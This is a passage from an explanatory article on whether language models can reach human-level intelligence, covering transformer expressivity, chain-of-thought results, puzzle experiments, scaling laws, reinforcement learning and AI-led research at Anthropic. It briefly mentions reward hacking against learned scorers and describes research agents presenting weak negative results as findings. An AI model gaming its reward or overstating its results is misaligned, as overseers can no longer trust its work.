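With only two cups there is a shortcut, because they end up in their original order exactly when the number of swaps is even, and a TC0 circuit can count all the swaps at once. Three or four cups allow more complicated shortcuts. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that with five or more, the problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to log n. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains that the five-cup problem is outside TC0 if, as most experts believe, TC0 is smaller than NC1.

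Nobody has proved that it is smaller. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) even lists as an open question whether TC0 is smaller than the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

Researchers use the five-cup problem because it represents many others. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other tracking problem in the same family can be converted into it. Such problems include following the pieces in a chess game and the characters in a story.

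The theorem hardly matters in practice for the cups. A solver can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combine those results in pairs until one is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. If each round took two layers, a 40-layer transformer with suitable weights could follow a million swaps and answer at once. A transformer would reach its limit much sooner on problems with no such shortcut.

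It would also be unfair to hold this limit against LLMs while letting people take their time, since a person who had to answer at a glance couldn't follow a thousand swaps either.

### How a chain of thought adds steps

A model with a chain of thought can solve the cup problem the way a person does. It outputs the new order after each swap, so it makes at least a thousand passes through the network for a thousand swaps. Each pass requires so little computation that a transformer with one or two layers is enough, as *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes.

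Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps in general. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens, and let TIME(f(n)) be the set that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to f(n). Ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

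where ⊆ means that every problem in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

The left half of this formula means that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens. Each token records one step, including the symbol written, the direction of movement and the new state. For the machine that adds 1 to the binary number 1011, the record would be "wrote 0, moved left", "wrote 0, moved left", "wrote 1, stopped". The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out from this record which symbol is now under the head:

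1. It adds up all the recorded movements to get the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. It retrieves the symbol written at that step, or the original input if the head hasn't been there before.

Attention is well suited to these operations because it can both average over earlier positions and pick out the one that matches. The transformer then applies the machine's table of rules and outputs the next token.

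The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta brings together results by several groups on how a transformer's power depends on the amount of intermediate text. For transformers whose numbers have roughly log n bits, the picture is:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
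| Proportional to n | Among others, every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, such as the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The fourth row covers every tractable yes-or-no question, but it allows the model to write a lot of text. If a problem needs n³ tokens for an input of n tokens, the model has to write a billion tokens for an input of 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be impractical.

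Their construction also differs slightly from the transformers that companies use. For example, it gives equal weight to all the best-matching positions and none to the rest, whereas real attention spreads some weight over every position. Later work has removed some of these differences. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved that transformers with ordinary attention and an unlimited chain of thought can compute anything a Turing machine can. The transformers in their proof also belong to a kind that can generalize to inputs longer than those in training. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that even with a fixed number of bits per number, a transformer can simulate a circuit with T gates using T steps of intermediate text.

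Any real model has a limited context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, so its chain of thought can't be unlimited. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) accounts for this by restating the earlier proofs as ways to build a transformer that simulates a Turing machine on all inputs within given time and memory limits. It also considers models that summarize their chain of thought as they go, much as a harness does when the context fills up.

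### Language models as general-purpose computers

The results so far are about transformers whose weights a mathematician can choose freely. Dale Schuurmans of Google asked what an existing LLM could compute. A model that reads at most 4,096 tokens and always gives the same output for the same input can receive only a finite number of different inputs, so it is weaker than a Turing machine. The same is true of a laptop with fixed storage or a person with no paper.

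Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this limit by connecting Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory that it could read and write. He then had it simulate a known universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. There is a stored prompt for each state, and the system repeats this cycle:

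1. Ordinary software retrieves the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. The LLM outputs a short text with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In state A with symbol 0, for example, the right output is to write 0, move right and go to state B.
3. Simple pattern-matching software stores these values in memory.

If the LLM responds correctly to every combination of state and symbol, the system as a whole can run any program, given enough memory. There are 30 combinations, but in one state the symbol makes no difference, so Schuurmans had to check only 29 prompts. The model answered all of them correctly without extra training.

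The proof is correct, but the LLM contributes so little to the system that a table with 29 lines could replace it. Schuurmans restricted the surrounding software to very simple operations so that it couldn't be universal on its own, but that software still keeps the memory and runs the cycle. He also reported that the method didn't work with every model he tried, and that he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if ..., then ..., else ...".

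In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used the text itself as the tape instead of a separate memory. At each step, the model receives the first two symbols of a long text and adds one or two symbols to the end. The window then moves along by one symbol. The text works as a queue, and with suitable rules it can imitate a tape head moving in either direction. Simulating the same 15-state machine this way takes 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. The team wrote a prompt containing all the rules and checked that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied each one correctly.

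The model that Schuurmans and colleagues call "unaided" still needs software to store the part of the text outside the window, move the window, and supply the rules again at every step. Chatbots don't normally run this way. The method is also extremely slow. On a tape of n symbols, one leftward step of the Turing machine takes 2n calls to the model, and one rightward step takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

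### Why universality settles so little

If some computer program matches human intelligence, an LLM with enough memory or working text could run that program step by step. Any argument from computability that LLMs can't reach human intelligence would therefore apply equally to every other computer. Anyone who accepts that human-level machines are possible but denies that LLMs can get there must object to something else, such as what training produces, how much the model costs to run, or how reliable it is.

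An LLM is too slow to be used this way in practice. Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match the brain. An LLM that produced 100 tokens per second and needed one token per operation would take about 300,000 years to perform one second's worth of those operations. If LLMs reach human level, it will be because their weights do most of the computation efficiently, or because they pass long calculations to ordinary programs.

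Universality also isn't evidence of intelligence, because very simple systems have it. One is Rule 110, a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight lines defines the system. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, given a suitable infinite starting pattern.

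Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, a primitive language model that uses a table to pick the next word from the previous three, can also simulate any Turing machine under their method of running it. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that almost every LLM with random weights is already a universal computer, and that training on text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If they are right, universality doesn't distinguish a good chatbot from a network that outputs gibberish.

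A universal computer still needs a program. In an LLM, training may have stored the program in the weights, a person may supply it in a prompt, or the model may write it itself. Like the universal approximation theorem, these theorems don't show that training will find suitable weights. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, relating these theorems to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

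### What trained models do with moving cups

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested video-capable models on a version of the cup problem. They generated 50 videos of a ball under one of three identical cups and 50 of a card among three face-down cards. Each video lasted about 12 seconds and showed five swaps. All the existing models did about as well as guessing, which is right a third of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, got 34%.

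Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects in a video is as hard as any problem in NC1, and they offer this as the theoretical reason models need intermediate steps. But the theorem can't explain why the models failed with three cups and five swaps, which is well within what a transformer can handle in one pass. The models also did no better than chance with two cups, and most started to fail after a single swap.

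The errors suggest a problem with perception. The Gemini models wrote out lists of swaps and followed them logically, but the lists often didn't match the video. Writing more intermediate text can't help much if it starts with an error. An earlier model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, got 56% on another test with similar games in which arrows in the picture marked each swap, but it did about as badly as the other models without arrows.

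When Liu and Lee trained models to give only the final answer, the models didn't learn the game, even with plenty of examples. They then trained Molmo2, a model that could already track objects, to write out the target object's path before answering. It got more than 90% right without external tools. A network can therefore be capable of a task in principle but fail at it after one kind of training and succeed after another.

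*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) offers a proof that reinforcement learning can teach a transformer to reason in steps by rewarding only correct final answers, without anyone writing out the steps, provided that the transformer trains on the right data.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested how well models carry out longer and longer sequences of steps. They used four puzzles:

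- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. She moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space and have to change places by sliding or jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
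- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The rules stay the same as the puzzles get bigger, and a simulator can check every move. Apple's team preferred these puzzles to standard mathematics tests partly because the models' training data may have included the answers to those tests.

The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. To move n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. The smallest number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out to

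M(n) = 2^n − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take more than a million.

The team compared reasoning models, which are LLMs trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, with ordinary versions of the same models. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

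On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, although this happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to produce shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them an explicit solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

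### Replies to the Apple experiments

A short reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the experiments tested the wrong thing. According to its acknowledgements, the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing, so the reply doesn't have the authority of an expert review, but anyone can check its objections.

One objection is that the test can require more output than the models are allowed. If a model needs about ten tokens to state a move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. The limit is 64,000, so no model could pass the test with 13 disks, however well it understood the puzzle. The comment also takes the results as evidence that models have some awareness of these limits, which could explain why they gave up early.

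Output limits can't fully explain the collapse in accuracy, because it also occurred on puzzles with short solutions. Checker Jumping with n checkers of each colour takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 20 of each colour take 440 moves, or about 4,400 tokens at the same rate of about 10 tokens per move. Finding the moves may take far more text than stating them, but the reasoning models cut their chains of thought short with most of their token allowance unused.

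The comment's objection about impossible puzzles is correct. In River Crossing with a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs. A scoring program that marks a model down for failing to solve such a puzzle, or for saying that it can't be solved, makes the model look worse than it is.

The comment adds that solution length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one. River Crossing can take far fewer, but the player has to search for them and may reach a dead end. A model that fails at a long Tower of Hanoi may have the right method and still make an error somewhere in a thousand moves, since small error rates compound. Most people would probably make mistakes too if they had to dictate 1,023 moves without looking at the disks.

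But the models failed even when they were given the algorithm, which is a real weakness. In theory, a transformer with a chain of thought can follow any algorithm, yet these models didn't reliably follow a simple one. This is good evidence that theorems about what transformers can compute are a poor guide to how dependable a trained model is. It's weaker evidence about LLMs in general, because all the models date from early 2025 or before, and the problem sizes at which they failed don't show what current models can do.

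The experiments also have little bearing on the tools reading of the route claim, because the models had to list the moves themselves. The comment recommends accepting other representations of a solution, and a program is the obvious one. For the Tower of Hanoi, the program needs only the procedure behind the formula for M(n): move n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 disks onto the largest disk. This takes a few lines of code for any number of disks. A model with a code interpreter would have to write those lines correctly once, and the interpreter would then list all 32,767 moves for 15 disks without a mistake.

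## The case that language models can reach human-level intelligence

With enough working text, a language model could in principle run any program that a computer can. What matters for the route claim is which programs training will find. The strongest case for optimism has four steps:

1. Predicting text well can require a model of whatever the text is about.
2. Larger networks and more text improve the predictions at a rate that engineers can forecast.
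3. Reinforcement learning takes the model beyond what people wrote, at least where a program can check the results.
4. If that still isn't enough, LLMs may do the research that finds a better design.

Steps 1 to 3 support the claim that language models are a route to human-level intelligence, if that claim includes models that use tools. Step 4 is a fallback that could work even if language models themselves never reach human level.

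### What it takes to predict text

Ilya Sutskever, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel. Near the end, the detective says "the murderer is", and the next word is a name. A network that keeps giving the right name a high probability in novels it has never seen has probably made some use of the clues.

The argument also has an exact form. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token given the text before it, and let q be the network's probabilities. The network's average penalty is

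L = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. KL is zero only if q matches p everywhere. A network could therefore reach the lowest possible loss only by capturing every regularity in the text, including those that exist because the author did some arithmetic or knew which way a river flows.

Real networks don't reach that minimum, and they can lower their loss a lot by using shortcuts. For example, a reader of detective novels who ignored the clues would still beat random guessing by always picking the helpful minor character whom nobody suspects. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a network has learned the subject or only the shortcuts.

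In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The trained transformer proposed an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. The team then trained a second network, called a probe, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white from the transformer's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% when the transformer was untrained. When the team changed the internal activity to represent a disc as flipped, the transformer's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. So the transformer was using an internal representation of the board to choose moves, even though it was trained only to predict the next item in a list.

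The Othello result shows that prediction can produce a model of the subject, which is all step 1 requires, but it doesn't show that prediction always will. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and a list of moves is enough to reconstruct the position. Text about medicine or family life is a much less complete record of what it describes.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls along smooth curves as engineers add weights, text and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the curves in 2022 after training more than 400 models. They fitted the formula

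L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, so it is an estimate of H(p). The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite network and finite text. Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Two DeepMind models make a good example because training them took similar amounts of computation, roughly 6ND operations each, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Gopher had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion. The last row of the table is an imaginary model with ten times as many weights and tokens as Chinchilla.

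| Model | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.0521 | 0.2511 | 1.9932 |
| Chinchilla | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.9367 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.8138 |

Gopher was limited mainly by having too little training text. The formula correctly implies that the smaller model, Chinchilla, should do better, and Chinchilla also answered 67.6% of the questions in a large collection of exams, compared with Gopher's 60%. The imaginary model would roughly halve the part of Chinchilla's loss above E, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and each such halving takes 100 times as much computation.

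E is much less certain than it looks, because nobody can train an infinite network to check it. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reanalysed Hoffmann's data in 2024, they found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, and they estimated E at 1.82. This higher value would leave considerably less loss for further scaling to remove.

### From lower loss to greater ability

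The formula predicts loss, but nobody has a formula for predicting ability from loss. Chinchilla's lower loss means that it typically assigns the right token a probability of 14.4%, compared with 13.6% for Gopher. From that difference alone, nobody could tell that Chinchilla would do much better in exams.

Human performance at predicting text doesn't provide a target either. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even quite small language models at guessing the next token. Those models were far less capable than people in nearly every other way, so a machine can beat people at prediction without coming close to human-level intelligence.

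A small fall in a language model's loss can accompany a large gain in reasoning, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens take little thought. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning. If a model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, it has learned to do the reasoning, but its average loss falls by only (ln 9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. Getting better at spelling or at imitating news reports could easily lower the loss more, so a large fall in loss may come with no gain in reasoning.

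All-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, it gets the whole answer right only 2.8% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent leaps in ability came from this kind of scoring. Even if they are right, a company that can forecast its next model's loss may still be surprised by what the model can do.

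Optimists therefore have to rely on past experience, in which models with lower losses have generally been able to do more. It is reasonable to expect this to continue for a while, but the scaling laws don't guarantee that it will continue up to human level.

### What more pretraining still buys

Outsiders now find it hard to measure the returns to pretraining, the initial training on next-token prediction. The leading companies seldom publish their models' size or loss, and they change the data, the network and the later training all at once.

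The evidence from 2025 was mixed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February and called its largest model, knew more and conversed better than its predecessor, but smaller models trained with reinforcement learning beat it at mathematics and science. Many commentators concluded that pretraining would bring little further improvement. In November Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, credited much of Gemini 3's improvement to better pretraining and reported "no walls in sight". He was promoting a product, though, and pretraining can improve without using more data or computing power.

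The supply of text is a more definite constraint. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Alibaba used 36 trillion to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. With Hoffmann's constants, going from 36 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.03, roughly half the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The constants may not apply to data of a different quality, and companies can stretch the supply. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as having new text. Companies can also add text that models generate, particularly when a program can check it.

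METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, made the most recent outside assessment of a leading AI company. From August to October 2026, it examined internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The finding also covers all kinds of training together, so it could hold even if pretraining is yielding less and less and reinforcement learning is making up the difference.

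### Learning from results instead of from people

A network trained only to imitate people can outperform them, contrary to the common objection that a network trained on human writing can at best write like a human. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on games by chess players rated at most 1000, which is beginner level. When it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, and the most popular move often avoids them. For example, if 101 people independently choose between two moves and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, though voting can't correct a mistake that nearly everybody makes.

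Reinforcement learning provides a better answer, because it rewards results. In one widely used method, the model writes G answers to the same problem, and answer i gets a reward rᵢ, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where r̄ is the average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. It makes the tokens of answer i more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative, with limits on how far the model can change at once. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. Then r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

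The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in January 2025 to train R1-Zero, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a tidy format, and supplied no worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought became longer, and it started to check its own work and try other approaches.

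Researchers disagree about how much of this was new. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that a model without reinforcement learning often solves at least as many problems as the trained version when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of getting at least one right answer in 256 attempts. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

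That would still be valuable, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick the right one out of 256. The gains might also build on each other. The model may go from solving a problem once in a million attempts to solving it once in a hundred, which gives the method successes to reward. Later in 2025 a team at Nvidia reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. The process can go far in a favourable case. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, played only against itself, and became stronger at Go than any human.

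But Go has a perfect simulator and an indisputable score. If all 16 of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If no program can check which answers are right, there is no reliable reward. Engineers can train a second network to score essays or business plans, but the model may learn to get high scores instead of doing the job well. Language models can therefore reach human-level intelligence this way only if skills learned on checkable tasks such as programming carry over to the rest of what people do, or if engineers find good ways to score the rest.

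### Language models as AI researchers

The indirect route avoids this problem if LLMs can help discover the missing method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

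If an LLM invented a human-level machine that contained no LLM, the claim that LLMs can themselves reach human-level intelligence would remain unproven, but companies and governments might not care. Someone who correctly predicts that LLMs are the wrong design could still be badly wrong about how soon the right one will arrive.

LLMs could help find a better design before they have human-level intelligence themselves, if people and models divide the work. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a model that does those things quickly can lead to a discovery sooner even if people have all the ideas. This indirect route would be circular if finding the design took human-level intelligence and LLMs had to do it alone.

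In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of this division of labour in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

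These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company derived them from messages on the workplace app Slack and other internal records, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. No standard method exists for comparing the result with another company's. The rise since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in how people at Anthropic work. But a share of the work doesn't measure speed, because a model could lead a quarter of the tasks and save very little time if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

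### How much faster research has become

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a near doubling. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

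The two findings are compatible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the system card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which is at the edge of METR's interval. METR also had newer data. A later system card, for Haiku 5.5, had put the speedup at 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

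There are good reasons to treat the 1.9 with caution. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warns that the benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because their tasks are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR could also be underestimating what will happen as models take over more of the research.

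Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI is speeding up the research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also said METR had found that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

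In informal polls, employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the company's. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how both numbers could be right anyway. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole becomes faster by

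1/((1 − f) + f/s).

With s = 12 and f = 0.52, the result is 1.9, so a twelvefold gain on about half of the work nearly doubles the overall speed. Even an infinite gain on that half would only slightly more than double it. The Decoder reports that checking code by hand had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The indirect route becomes much more powerful if models can also do the remaining half, which includes deciding what to work on and recognizing when an idea has failed.

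### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested those abilities directly. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's main question to an agent, a language model in a harness that lets it work by itself for long periods. The agent used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The original researchers then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

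The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the original researchers took. They then tested the ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

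The agents sent drafts to other AI systems for dozens of rounds of review and never got an acceptance. Those reviews raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers did, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They seem to have lacked judgement about how to use their knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they may have favoured their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, nearly all the same failures occurred. They plan further tests with newer models.

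Earlier papers by AI systems had passed peer review, including one at a workshop and one at a main conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues give these acceptances little weight because a company can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

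METR's results are fairly consistent with the rejected papers. Agents have beaten experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster, which are the tasks reinforcement learning suits best. A lot of AI progress comes from such work, so Anthropic can move faster with agents that would fail as independent scientists. The indirect route looks promising if human-level AI needs only many more of these improvements. But LeCun believes it needs a new idea about how machines should learn, and there is still little evidence that LLMs will supply one.

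### The claim that models are already there

Some researchers think this argument is out of date because LLMs have already reached human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, answer yes. The four, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, write that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

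Chen and colleagues compare the evidence for intelligence in machines with the evidence people accept about each other. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes three tiers of this evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier requires gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and colleagues argue that the best LLMs have reached the expert tier, and that it would be unfair to require the highest tier of a machine when few people reach it. Their evidence, quoted in Briefly, includes GPT-4.5's 73% score in Jones and Bergen's imitation game and theorems that LLMs have helped mathematicians prove.

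A published reply objects that the comment treats people and LLMs as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. It argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon from which we get the concept, whereas engineers built LLMs and know that they work by optimizing the prediction of tokens. This objection is weak if intelligence means what a system can do. Also, knowing how engineers trained a network reveals little about how it works. Li's team knew exactly how they had trained their Othello network, but still needed probes to discover that it kept track of the board.

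The tiers are easier to criticize. They consist mostly of conversations, contests and hard problems. We can assume that a person who did well at all of them could also learn an unfamiliar job over the next year, but whether an LLM could is one of the main points in dispute. Chen and colleagues make a good case that LLMs have met many of the standards people used to propose for machine intelligence, but they don't show that LLMs can match people across everything people can do or learn. The agents in Kirgis's experiment failed at work that trained researchers do routinely.

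### What AI researchers thought about scaling

The most quoted survey on whether language models can reach human-level intelligence is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. It had 475 respondents, of whom two-thirds were based mainly in universities and about a fifth were students. In its chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

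News reports often presented this as a judgment about LLMs. The Decoder's headline was "Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI", though the article itself refers to existing AI systems. Fortune (2025) quoted the original phrase but presented the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling up LLMs won't reach human level. The question covered all current approaches, including many besides LLMs, but asked only about scaling them up. A respondent who expected one new training method to be enough would have answered "unlikely", and so might Hassabis, who thinks only one or two breakthroughs may be missing.

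The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people either, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic, meaning programs that manipulate explicit facts and rules. That is a stronger sign of doubt about LLMs than the 76%, although an LLM that hands its logic problems to an ordinary program might meet the requirement. The panel behind the survey worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research.

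## Compounding errors, sensory data and world models

LeCun argues that errors pile up in long answers, that text contains too little information about the world, and that an LLM can't predict what its own actions will do. In April 2026 he said the industry was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence and called this "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he accepts that LLMs are strong in areas where language supports reasoning, such as code, mathematics and law. His arguments are independent, and they don't all count against the same version of the claim that LLMs are a route to human-level intelligence.

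### How errors multiply

In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun put the argument about errors as a formula. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good, and these chances are independent. An answer of n tokens then succeeds with probability

P = (1 − e)^n.

If a model makes one such error per 1,000 tokens, and the model or its harness repairs 99% of these errors, e falls to 0.00001.

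| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 99% of errors repaired | 99.0% | 90.5% |

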